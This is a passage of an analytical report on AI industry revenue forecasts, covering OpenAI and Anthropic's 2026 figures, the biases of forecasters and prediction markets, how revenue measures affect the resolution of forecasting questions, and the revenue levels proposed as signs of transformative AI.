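The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites another anonymous source for OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because the company published them while preparing to go public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives Anthropic's annualized revenue, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the sales from the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

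| Company | Measure (2026 unless stated) | Amount | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | annualized, end of September | close to $50 billion | company-stated | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI | annualized, end of November | $50 billion | leaked | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI | revenue, July to September | $10 billion | leaked | The Straits Times |
| Anthropic | annualized, end of September | about $71 billion | company-stated | NDTV Profit |
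| Anthropic | annualized, end of October | about $81 billion | company-stated | NDTV Profit |
| Anthropic | revenue, July to September | $16.96 billion | regulatory filing | Financial Express |
| Anthropic | revenue, January to September | $33.24 billion | regulatory filing | Financial Express |
| xAI | annualized, late 2025 or 2026 | below $1 billion | outside estimate | You and Bye |

Probably none of these figures is audited. Companies preparing to list in the United States usually file quarterly results without a full audit, although investors can sue them over serious misstatements. Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. When a customer buys model access through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own share, so adding their figures mixes two methods.

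With that reservation, the latest figures for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to $131 billion. Cotra's median for the combined annualized revenue of the same three companies in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20 percent chance of less than $60 billion and a 20 percent chance of more than $300 billion. Her median will probably be too low again, because the total would have to fall by $21 billion within weeks to match it. If Anthropic kept adding $10 billion a month and OpenAI stayed flat, the total would reach about $151 billion at the end of December, or 1.4 times her median. The total would then be well inside her range, and the miss would be smaller than in 2025.

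Cotra made a significant arithmetic error in this forecast. She described $110 billion as about a fivefold increase, in line with her best guess at the growth in 2025, but it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from. A fivefold increase would have been about $152 billion.

AI Digest has also repeated its survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited forecasts on revenue, benchmarks and public opinion until 25 January 2026. Before answering, respondents could look up how the previous year's group had done, including its underestimate of revenue. When the organisers score the survey, they will be able to see whether access to past results improves people's forecasts or makes them overcorrect.

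People inside the industry did not foresee the growth of 2026 either. At an AI conference, apparently in late 2025, more than 300 people answered an anonymous survey about what OpenAI's annualized revenue would be at the end of 2026. Most were founders of AI companies, and investors were the next largest group. The median forecast was $30 billion, according to *Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey*. One month before the deadline, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion.

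Forecasters underestimated Anthropic by even more. In November 2025, traders on Manifold's *Anthropic Revenue in 2026* thought revenue for the calendar year would most likely be $20 billion to $25 billion, and they gave only a 4 percent chance to more than $50 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months, and if its fourth quarter only matches its third, the total for the year will be $50.2 billion. The market had only nine traders, but their expectations were not unusually cautious for the time.

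*AI 2027*, a much-discussed 2025 scenario by Lifland and others about rapid progress towards superhuman AI, was less cautious. It predicted that the leading AI company would have more than $45 billion in revenue in 2026. A Manifold question on this prediction uses calendar-year revenue. By that measure, Anthropic is on course to pass the threshold narrowly. OpenAI, which had the most revenue of any AI developer when the scenario was published, is on course to miss it. OpenAI had about $22 billion in revenue in the first nine months of the year, and a fourth quarter at an annual rate of $50 billion would add $12.5 billion, for a total of about $34.5 billion.

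### Is there a general bias?

Most of these forecasts were too low. Forecasters may generally underestimate AI revenue, in which case they should raise their current forecasts. Or a few events may have surprised everyone at once, so that the errors in different surveys and markets reflect the same surprises.

The number of respondents doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because all 317 people who answered the AI Digest question, including Cotra, were forecasting the same number. The Metaculus forecasters were predicting it too. If Anthropic had done worse in 2025, nearly all of these forecasts would have been more accurate. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 cover two companies in each of two years, so there are at most four independent outcomes, and fewer if the companies' results are linked.

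The two companies' results in 2026 look more like a surprise about Anthropic than a general bias. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to each company's past revenue and found growth of 3.4 times a year for OpenAI and 10 times for Anthropic. It also noted reports that the companies themselves expected less, with OpenAI budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic projecting 4 times at most. Applying these rates to each company's revenue at the start of 2026 gives the following amounts:

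| Annualized revenue | Start of 2026 | Company's plan, end of 2026 | Epoch AI's trend, end of October | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $21 billion | $46 billion | $58 billion | $50 billion |
| Anthropic | $9 billion | at most $36 billion | $61 billion | $81 billion |
| Together | $30 billion | at most $82 billion | $119 billion | $131 billion |

The column of company plans is rough, since the plans may have referred to revenue booked over the year. But OpenAI's revenue was close to its plan and below its trend, while Anthropic's was more than double its plan and above a trend that already looked extreme. The errors from extending the two trends partly cancelled, so the predicted total was within about 10 percent of the real one. This may be because the companies compete for the same customers, which would make their combined revenue easier to forecast than either company's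 alone.

OpenAI has also fallen short of forecasts based on its private data. Sources told The Wall Street Journal that November's $50 billion was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies that OpenAI had expected a little over $60 billion. Hindustan Times attributes the shortfall largely to a poor reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. If OpenAI's managers can overestimate revenue by that much within a single quarter, outside forecasters can't be sure that they will always underestimate it.

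There is better evidence for a narrower bias, expecting growth to slow too soon. Respondents to the 2025 survey wrote of revenue growing two to three times a year, and You and Bye calculate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown 3.1 times in 2024. It then grew 4.7 times in 2025 and another 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. A model in which Anthropic's growth dropped to 7 times a year after July 2025 fitted Epoch AI's data moderately better than one with constant growth. But it would have put Anthropic's revenue at about $46 billion at the end of October 2026, little more than half the real figure.

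Expecting a slowdown was still reasonable. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100 percent a year, as You and Bye point out. Forecasts that apply this pattern to AI companies will be too low every year until growth slows, which may now have begun. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by more than 140 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47 percent in the third, according to The Straits Times. The two companies' combined annualized revenue has risen from $105 billion in August to $131 billion, a much slower pace than in the spring.

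You and Bye suggest that revenue jumped in 2026 because AI systems for writing software had become good enough for customers to start buying them on a large scale, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. This explanation also fits Hanson's lost bet, since ChatGPT had brought OpenAI a similar jump in revenue in 2022 and 2023. If revenue grows in bursts like these, forecasters who extend a trend will be roughly right in ordinary years and far too low when a new kind of product succeeds. They can allow for this by widening the upper end of their ranges, as Cotra did for 2026. Her 80th percentile is 2.7 times her median, while her median is 1.8 times her 20th percentile.

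Some forecasters seem to underestimate AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute concluded soon afterwards that the median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially. But the AI Digest respondents had been close to right on most benchmarks, so a low opinion of the technology can't explain why they misjudged how much more customers would pay for it.

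Correcting forecasts for a general bias would not have worked well so far. The 2025 result was 1.9 times the survey's median. Multiplying Cotra's 2026 median by the same factor gives $209 billion. To reach that, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to add $78 billion to their latest combined figure by the end of December.

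## What decides whether a revenue question resolves yes or no?

Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was above or below $5 billion depending on the measure. The company announced that its run rate had risen from $1 billion at the start of the year to $5 billion by August, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*, and it ended December at about $9 billion. But its calendar-year revenue was $4.585 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. A question on whether Anthropic would reach $5 billion in 2025, or any other threshold between $4.6 billion and $9 billion, would therefore have resolved yes by run rate and no by calendar-year revenue.

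### Run rate and calendar-year revenue

The gap between the two measures depends on growth. Suppose that a company's revenue runs at r dollars a year on 1 January and grows by a constant percentage, so that it is g times as high on 31 December. After a fraction t of the year, revenue runs at r × gᵗ. Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the year's revenue, r(g − 1) ÷ ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. The run rate at the end of the year is rg, so:

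year-end run rate ÷ calendar-year revenue = g ln g ÷ (g − 1)

If revenue rises by a constant number of dollars instead, the year's total is the average of the first and last rates, and the ratio is 2g ÷ (g + 1).

| Growth over the year (g) | Ratio with constant percentage growth | Ratio with constant dollar growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.01 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 2.47 | 1.80 |

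Anthropic's run rate grew about ninefold in 2025. The actual ratio was 9 ÷ 4.585, or 1.96, which is between the two columns because the company's percentage growth slowed during the year. *How Anthropic makes money* (Morningstar) gives revenue of $787 million for the second quarter, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives $1,382 million for the third. That leaves $376 million for the first quarter and $2,040 million for the fourth. Revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second but rose by less than half from the third to the fourth. For OpenAI and Anthropic together, which grew by a factor of 4.75, the formula gives 1.97, and the actual ratio was about 1.8.

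By the same formula, if a company's revenue doubles every year, its revenue over twelve months reaches $100 billion about 5.7 months after its run rate does. If revenue grows fivefold every year, the delay is 5.2 months. The choice of measure therefore matters most when a company's run rate crosses the threshold in the last half-year before the deadline.

The choice between run rate and calendar-year revenue could decide one private bet. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes someone called Charles, who bet that Anthropic's run rate would not grow tenfold in 2026. Charles had given up hope of winning, but by the time of the filing in late October he thought he had maybe a 30 percent chance. He loses if the run rate reaches about $90 billion by the end of December, and it was $81 billion at the end of October. If he had bet on calendar-year revenue instead, he would almost certainly lose,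 because Anthropic needs only $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter to reach ten times its 2025 total, which is $45.9 billion, and it brought in $17 billion in the third.

Forecasters can also use the revenue of the previous twelve months, or multiply the latest quarter by four. On 30 September 2026 the four measures gave very different figures for Anthropic:

| Measure | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
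| Last full calendar year (2025) | $4.6 billion |
| Previous twelve months | $35 billion |
| Latest quarter × 4 | $68 billion |
| Run rate stated by the company | about $71 billion |

The last two figures are both "annualized revenue", and a threshold of $70 billion falls between them. The gap can be much wider when growth is faster. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's announcement of 6 April that its run rate had passed $30 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter just ended was $4.73 billion, which is $18.9 billion when multiplied by four.

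Companies also choose their own formulas for run rate. Anthropic reportedly takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13, and adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions. This comes from a Reuters Breakingviews column, quoted by Willison, that relied on one unnamed person. The method is sensible because 13 periods of 28 days make 364 days and each period has four weekends. Multiplying a calendar month by twelve is less reliable, because a company with the same sales every day would report an 11 percent higher run rate for March than for February, which is three days shorter.

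### Whose sales count

The answer to the Metaculus question on whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic will have $100 billion in revenue in 2027 may depend on how DeepMind's revenue is counted. DeepMind is a division of Google, and its Gemini models earn money through cloud contracts, subscriptions and search advertising. Google's parent company, Alphabet, doesn't report how much of that money the models bring in. Search advertising alone earns Google well over $100 billion a year, so someone who credited all of it to DeepMind would resolve the question yes, while someone who counted only direct sales of Gemini might resolve it no.

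xAI has become just as hard to measure since SpaceX bought it, because its sales are now part of SpaceX's. SpaceX is also one of the companies with which Anthropic has signed large contracts, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If SpaceX reported a single figure for AI, it might include Anthropic's payments. Adding that figure to Anthropic's revenue would count some money twice, first when customers pay Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays SpaceX.

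Sales through cloud platforms cause a larger problem, because OpenAI books only its share of them and Anthropic books the full price. US accounting rules allow both. A company books the full price if it controls the product until the customer receives it, and only its own share if another firm is the seller.

Cloud platforms brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The cloud companies bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic's fees to them and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from almost nothing a year earlier. Subtracting those fees would lower its revenue for the half-year by 17 percent, from $16.3 billion to about $13.6 billion. The same percentage reduction would lower October's run rate from $81 billion to about $68 billion.

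The difference is large enough to affect which company seemed to be ahead in the spring. You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at around $55 billion at the end of March. Subtracting Anthropic's $30 billion leaves about $25 billion for OpenAI, so Anthropic seemed to have overtaken it. If Anthropic had left out its partners' fees, the two would have been about level.

Some revenue is also doubtful because it comes from customers who break the company's terms of service. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from such customers, probably including AI developers who trained their own models on Claude's answers. These customers did pay, but Anthropic would lose the revenue if it banned them. Excluding even 5 percent would lower Anthropic's likely 2026 revenue from just over $50 billion to below $48 billion.

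### Which reports count

AI Digest's survey asked for "publicly reported annualized revenues", a phrase that may or may not cover leaks. Manifold's *OpenAI highest annualized revenue run rate by end of June 2026* has more careful rules. It accepts company announcements and credible reports from outlets such as Reuters and The Wall Street Journal, but not rumours or analysts' estimates. The run rate can be a month's revenue times twelve, a quarter's revenue times four or an explicitly stated recurring figure, and the highest of these decides the result. One credible report is enough to resolve a threshold yes unless another reliable source contradicts it.

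OpenAI's conflicting figures for September 2026 show how that last rule could fail. Under the June market's rules, a similar market for September with a $65 billion threshold would probably have resolved yes on 29 September, when the leaked figure of nearly $70 billion came out. The chief financial officer's figure of close to $50 billion came out in November, too late to change the resolution.

The June market also depended on when reports came out. OpenAI was still private on 30 June, so only figures published by that day could count. You and Bye put its run rate above $40 billion in late August. If it grew steadily from $25 billion at the end of March, it was about $33 billion at the end of June. Thresholds of $40 billion and above should therefore have resolved no, though this is inferred from later reports and not from the market's recorded outcome. In early May the market, which had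 only two traders, gave $40 billion a 58 percent chance and $50 billion a 39 percent chance. OpenAI had probably passed the lowest threshold, $30 billion, by the end of June, but that threshold would still have resolved no if nobody had published a high enough figure in time.

The market's author also included a rule for a stock-market listing. If OpenAI had gone public by 30 June, the rule allowed up to 45 days for its quarterly report to appear, and the quarter's revenue would have been multiplied by four. This would rarely have changed the result, because the market counted only the highest figure, and a fast-growing company's latest quarter times four is usually lower than its latest month times twelve. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion, or $26.8 billion a year, below every threshold in the market.

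### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic sent US regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The company published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has filed only confidentially. It announced the filing because it expected the news to leak, Bonifacic (2026) reported on 8 June in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. It has since postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so outsiders still rely on leaks and executives' statements for its revenue.

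Readers can check earlier reports against Anthropic's filings. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, from December 2025, gives two figures for Anthropic's 2025 revenue, one from the Financial Times and a much higher one in its own table.

| Period | Earlier report | Filed revenue | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (Financial Times) | $4.2 billion | $4.585 billion | −8% |
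| 2025 (Asianet Newsable's table) | $7 billion | $4.585 billion | +53% |
| January to March 2026 (Morningstar) | $4.73 billion | $4.731 billion | 0% |
| April to June 2026 (Morningstar) | over $11.5 billion | $11.555 billion | about 0% |
| July to September 2026 (Zvi, citing Bloomberg) | $16.8 billion | $16.956 billion | −1% |

The reports on completed quarters were accurate to within about 1 percent. The Financial Times figure was off by 8 percent, which is understandable for a forecast of a year that had not yet ended. The $7 billion may have come from confusing two measures, since the same table gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $20 billion, the annualized figure its chief executive expected by the end of the year. These comparisons suggest that question writers should worry more about mislabeled but accurate figures than about invented ones. But they cover only one company, and the reports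 on OpenAI in September were much further apart.

US rules required an audit of Anthropic's 2025 revenue but not of its 2026 figures, which Rijo describes as unaudited. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, doesn't guarantee the figures either, according to the cover of the prospectus. But SEC staff review drafts and can ask a company to explain its accounting. Anthropic amended its draft five times before publishing it.

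A stock market listing makes a company's calendar-year revenue much easier to establish, but it helps less with run rates. US accounting rules don't define a run rate, and a company can change its formula or stop publishing the figure. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November left the October run rate blank, and the company filled it in about a week later, but it has no duty to publish a run rate for December.

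Audited figures also arrive late. Large listed companies have 60 days after the end of the year to file their annual reports, so Anthropic's audited revenue for 2027 will probably come out around the end of February 2028. The Metaculus question is due to resolve on 3 January, almost two months earlier. If the companies' revenue is close to $100 billion, Metaculus will have to wait or rely on estimates.

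### The letter and the spirit of a question

Manifold's *OpenAI reaches $100B revenue in 2028?* includes a statement of its purpose, which is to find out whether AI is a bubble. Its author asked traders to point out any case in which the wording and that purpose might lead to different answers. In May 2026, the market had 33 traders and stood at 57 percent.

By then nobody had settled whether the market was about run rate or calendar-year revenue. The market's author thought run rate was cleaner and more standard. Greg Burnham, one of the traders, preferred calendar-year revenue because OpenAI's own projection used it and a figure based on a short period is noisier, though he thought the two versions would probably have nearly the same answer. They differ more than he suggested. Starting from a run rate of $50 billion at the end of November 2026, OpenAI would need to grow by about 39 percent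 a year for its run rate to reach $100 billion by the end of 2028, and by about 54 percent a year for its calendar-year revenue in 2028 to reach $100 billion.

The author then proposed a compromise, still tentative in May, under which the market would resolve yes once OpenAI made $100 billion in any twelve-month period. A run rate calculated from one very good day would not count. If OpenAI built AGI in late 2028 and was earning at a rate of trillions a year by December, the market would still resolve no unless the twelve-month total had reached $100 billion. The author accepted that result for simplicity, even though AI would clearly not have been a bubble in that case.

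The author also wanted to exclude sales subsidised by investors, and gave the example of MoviePass, a US company that sold cinema subscriptions for about $10 a month, paid full price for the tickets, and went bankrupt. If OpenAI reached $100 billion in revenue in 2027 by using investors' money to subsidise its customers and then collapsed, the author wanted the question to resolve no.

This rule would be hard to apply. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That loss may not be a subsidy to customers, because OpenAI also spends heavily on research and training new models, which it could cut without charging customers more. To tell whether it sells below cost, outsiders would need to know what it spends on serving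 customers, and a private company doesn't have to publish that.

The author tentatively proposed delaying the resolution if there were credible doubts about subsidies, and checking that revenue for 2028 was still above $100 billion. The author would use another Manifold market to judge whether the doubts were credible. The delay would catch a subsidy that ran out before the end of 2028, but not one that lasted longer. Traders in the first market would also have a reason to bet in the second on whichever answer helped their first bet, whatever they believed.

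Discretion like this makes a market's price harder to interpret. Suppose a trader thinks OpenAI has a 70 percent chance of reaching $100 billion, and that if it does, there is a 10 percent chance that the author will reject the revenue as subsidised. She should value the market at 63 percent (0.7 × 0.9). Someone who reads that price as a revenue forecast will put OpenAI's chances 7 points below her estimate, and won't know how much of the doubt is about the author.

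Following the spirit of a question makes more sense when it runs for many years, because nobody can foresee every merger or accounting change. For a question that resolves within a year or two, it's better to follow the letter, provided the author has anticipated the likely problems. If the author also wants to know something else, such as whether sales cover their costs, they can write a second question about it.

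### A model question

A question on Anthropic's revenue in 2027 can avoid most of these problems: "Will Anthropic's revenue for calendar year 2027 be at least $150 billion?" If the company starts 2027 with a run rate of $100 billion and grows by a constant percentage, it would have to slightly more than double in size that year. The rules could read as follows:

| Issue | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | Count total revenue from 1 January to 31 December 2027, in US dollars and without adjusting for inflation. Ignore run rates and multiplied quarterly figures. |
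| Evidence | Use Anthropic's first annual report to the SEC for 2027. If Anthropic has not filed one by 30 June 2028, add up its four quarterly figures from SEC filings or official earnings releases. If any of the four is missing, cancel the question. Ignore press reports. |
| Cloud sales | Count them as Anthropic books them. If Anthropic changes its method and also publishes the total under the old one, use the old one. |
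| Takeovers | Subtract the revenue of any company that Anthropic buys after 1 January 2027, if the annual report states it. If another company buys Anthropic and stops reporting its revenue separately, cancel the question. |
| Doubtful revenue | Count everything in the reported total, including subsidised sales and sales to customers who broke the terms of service. |
| Early resolution | Resolve yes as soon as quarterly revenue in SEC filings for 2027 adds up to $150 billion. |
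| Corrections | Do not change the result if Anthropic corrects its accounts after the question has resolved. |
| Disputes | Follow these rules even where they seem to conflict with the purpose of the question. |

The question is about one company because a total for Anthropic and OpenAI would mix two ways of booking cloud sales. A writer who needs a combined figure could subtract Anthropic's partner fees, if the company publishes them in enough detail.

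Questions with these rules resolve slowly and don't measure subsidies, but companion questions can help with both. One could be about the run rate on 31 December 2027, calculated with Anthropic's current formula, and be cancelled if the company doesn't publish it. Another could be whether Anthropic's 2027 revenue will exceed its combined spending on computing and partner fees. This is a strict test, because computing spending includes the cost of training new models. Anthropic would have passed it in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion and it spent $8.9 billion on computing and roughly $2.7 billion on fees.

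## What level of revenue has been proposed as a sign of transformative AI?

The proposals range from $100 billion a year for a single company to more than half of the world's annual output, or over $60 trillion. Most of the lower figures come from extending sales trends, and the higher ones from considering what human work is worth.

### One hundred billion dollars

Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and forecast two revenue milestones before then. He expected OpenAI to reach a revenue run rate of $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. According to a set of notes on his essay *Situational Awareness*, he also expected one big technology company to reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026.

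Both forecasts follow roughly from his assumption that OpenAI's revenue would keep doubling every six months. From $2 billion in February 2024, that pace gives $10 billion in April 2025 and $100 billion in December 2026, so his dates were a few months ahead of his own trend. OpenAI is now well behind that trend, with $50 billion in November 2026. Anthropic is much closer, with $81 billion at the end of October, and will pass $100 billion around the end of December if it keeps adding $10 billion a month. Whether Microsoft or Google met the forecast depends on how much of their cloud and advertising sales is attributed to AI.

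The $100 billion figure also supported Aschenbrenner's forecast that companies would build computing clusters costing $1 trillion or more by 2030, since sales on that scale would help justify the spending. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, similarly examined how OpenAI could earn enough for an AI takeoff in 2027. Its simplest model had OpenAI's revenue run rate growing 9.4 percent a month from $2 billion in December 2023 and reaching $100 billion in the summer of 2027.

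In both arguments, revenue funds progress rather than providing evidence of it, as a signpost is supposed to. A developer with $100 billion in sales can afford far more chips than one with $10 billion, but the chips may not produce AGI. Low revenue would not rule out AGI either, as long as investors were willing to cover the shortfall.

The Metaculus question about 2027 uses the same figure and requires only one of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to reach it. "Revenue in 2027" most naturally means calendar-year revenue, though it could also mean a run rate reached during the year. The question opened in June 2025, and $100 billion was more than seven times the run rate OpenAI reported that August. On 19 June 2026, the question's two forecasters put the chance at 82.5 percent, and it now looks higher. If Anthropic enters 2027 with a run rate of $100 billion, it can reach the threshold without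 further growth.

Several ordinary companies have passed $100 billion in annual revenue, including the discount chain Walmart. Epoch AI found seven US companies in the past fifty years that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in about a decade or less. Tesla and Meta took seven years; Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight; Walmart took nine; and Google took ten. OpenAI's projections in 2025 implied growth from $13 billion that year to about $96 billion in 2028, and Epoch AI found no company that had grown so fast from so high a level. Anthropic could go from $4.6 billion in 2025 to more than $100 billion in 2027. The speed of that growth would be extraordinary, but a threshold based only on the amount of revenue would not measure it.

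### The missing trillions

Dwarkesh Patel argues that real AGI would earn trillions of dollars a year. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he defines AGI as AI that could fully automate about 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so employers would have good reason to pay trillions for a substitute. Employers were paying AI developers a tiny fraction of that, so Patel concluded that the models could not yet do the work.

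The usual reply is that businesses are slow to adopt new technology, which Patel calls "cope". He argues that a human-level AI should be easier to take on than a new employee because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring people is also risky because an employer can't easily tell which candidates are good, whereas a company that had found one good AI worker could run more copies of it. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that AGI should be able to join an economy straight away because skilled and enterprising immigrants already do.

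Patel exaggerated the gap when he said AI developers' revenue was four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, too low. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, and a thousand times that is $30 trillion, which is already in the tens of trillions. The latest combined figure, $131 billion, would have to grow about 230-fold to reach $30 trillion.

He also predicted that AI models would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 and still fall short of AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in August 2026. This is consistent with his claim that AGI would earn trillions, but it is some evidence against his view that models become useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect.

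Patel put the argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that AGI had not arrived. He thought a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be one to three years away, but he was less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Trillions in revenue might follow one or two years later, or even five, though he doubted it would take five.

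His evidence was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer at a large company can set it up as easily as one at a startup, yet startups adopt it many months earlier. Large companies need approval from lawyers and security staff, and executives have to explain the cost to the managers below them. The comparison is good because both groups are buying the same product, but it doesn't fully separate adoption from ability, since a bank's old and tangled software may be harder for the model to work on than a startup's. Patel's argument could still hold with a delay of months, because he needs only to show that trillions in revenue would follow AGI fairly soon.

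Amodei's spending is better evidence that he expects a delay. Anthropic has to order computing capacity a year or two in advance. If it assumed tenfold growth, it would plan for $1 trillion in annualized revenue at the end of 2027 and buy capacity to match. Amodei said that if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) reported this as his reason for spending more cautiously than the largest technology companies. Patel replied that he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing capacity to run a real country of geniuses, and that the geniuses could start their own companies if drug companies and banks were slow to hire them.

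Amodei and Patel disagree about how much revenue the industry will earn in 2030. Amodei said he found it hard to imagine revenue not reaching trillions of dollars before then. In the slowest case he found plausible, the industry would earn in the low hundreds of billions in 2028, when the geniuses arrived, and trillions two years later. Patel expects hundreds of billions in 2030 and AGI within a decade or two.

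Patel and Amodei also disagree about what AI would need to earn trillions in revenue. Patel thinks it needs to learn on the job as people do, by building up knowledge of a particular employer over months. Amodei expects progress on this kind of learning, but he thinks existing methods are enough to earn trillions without it. If he is right, AI companies could pass Patel's threshold with systems that don't meet Patel's definition of AGI.

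Slow adoption could produce the same result. You and Bye argue that if OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and AI progress then stops completely, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, because existing models will keep spreading to new customers. Revenue of $1 trillion in 2035 might therefore reflect the abilities of models from 2027.

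### Deriving a level from wages

Patel's argument has an unstated assumption about price, which becomes clear if we write out how revenue depends on work:

revenue = share of work done × price relative to the wage × total wages

In the interview with Amodei, Patel put the world's wages at about $50 trillion a year. Suppose that AI does a tenth of the work, measured by what people now earn for it, and that AI companies charge a tenth of the wage. Their revenue is then 0.1 × 0.1 × $50 trillion, or $500 billion a year. Changing the two shares changes the answer enormously:

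| Share of work done by AI | Price 1% of wage | Price 10% of wage | Price 50% of wage | Price equal to wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | $50 billion | $250 billion | $500 billion |
| 10% | $50 billion | $500 billion | $2.5 trillion | $5 trillion |
| 50% | $250 billion | $2.5 trillion | $12.5 trillion | $25 trillion |
| 100% | $500 billion | $5 trillion | $25 trillion | $50 trillion |

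AI companies could earn $500 billion by doing 1 percent of the world's work at full price, 10 percent of it at a tenth of the price, or all of it at a hundredth of the price. The first would be a successful new industry, and the last would be a transformation larger than the industrial revolution. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the price as well as the revenue.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest combined run rate, $131 billion, is 0.26 percent of $50 trillion. At a tenth of the human wage, their systems would be doing 2.6 percent of the world's paid work. At a hundredth, they would be doing 26 percent, which seems far too high, since people would surely have noticed. Both figures assume that every sale replaces paid work. Many customers use chatbots for fun, or for small jobs they would never have paid a person to do, so the real share is lower at any given price.

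Total wages may not stay fixed either. If AI took over many jobs, wages might fall in those occupations and rise in others that still needed people. The formula is therefore most reliable when AI does a small share of the work, but its users are usually interested in very large shares.

The same problem affects a threshold for one occupation. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a post about AGI forecasts, one commenter suggested watching for the point at which revenue from AI for coding seems about to pass the combined income of all software engineers. If there are 30 million engineers earning an average of $50,000, that threshold is $1.5 trillion. But if AI did all of their work for a tenth of the cost, sellers would take in only $150 billion. Revenue would then never reach the threshold unless cheaper software led customers to order ten times as much of it, which is at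 least possible.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), former Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil gives reasons to expect high prices. He argues that computers have the greatest advantage over people in tasks that human brains did not evolve to do. By his estimates, they are billions of times faster at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at longer tasks such as researching a question online. As AI takes over more human work, the tasks left will be those where its advantage is smallest. He therefore expects AI that can do all remote work to need at first at least as much computing as the brains of the people it replaces.

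He supports this with a rough estimate that in early 2025 the AI industry took in about $10,000 a year for every H100, a standard Nvidia chip, or its equivalent in other chips. That was close to world output per person, and income per chip had stayed roughly constant since ChatGPT came out, even though models had become much more capable. This suggests that AI work was not yet drastically cheaper than human work. But the figure reflects the price of computing more than the price of a finished task. If better software let one chip do the work of ten people, competing sellers might still charge only enough to cover the chip.

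### Twenty trillion dollars and above

Erdil used wages to set a threshold for the full automation of remote work, meaning any job that someone could do from home. He started with the United States, where workers receive about 60 percent of GDP and such jobs account for 46 percent of wages. Wages for those jobs come to about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so he multiplied by four to get roughly $30 trillion worldwide. He reduced this to $20 trillion because a smaller share of jobs can be done remotely in most other countries.

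In the wage formula, Erdil set the price equal to the wage. If the price were a tenth of the wage, the same amount of automation would bring in $2 trillion rather than $20 trillion. He also compared the threshold with Nvidia's revenue rather than AI developers' revenue, because Nvidia publishes quarterly results and sells chips to the whole industry. This makes the threshold even harder to reach. Customers who buy AI services pay for electricity, buildings and staff as well as chips, so total spending on AI would have to exceed $20 trillion for Nvidia's revenue to reach that level.

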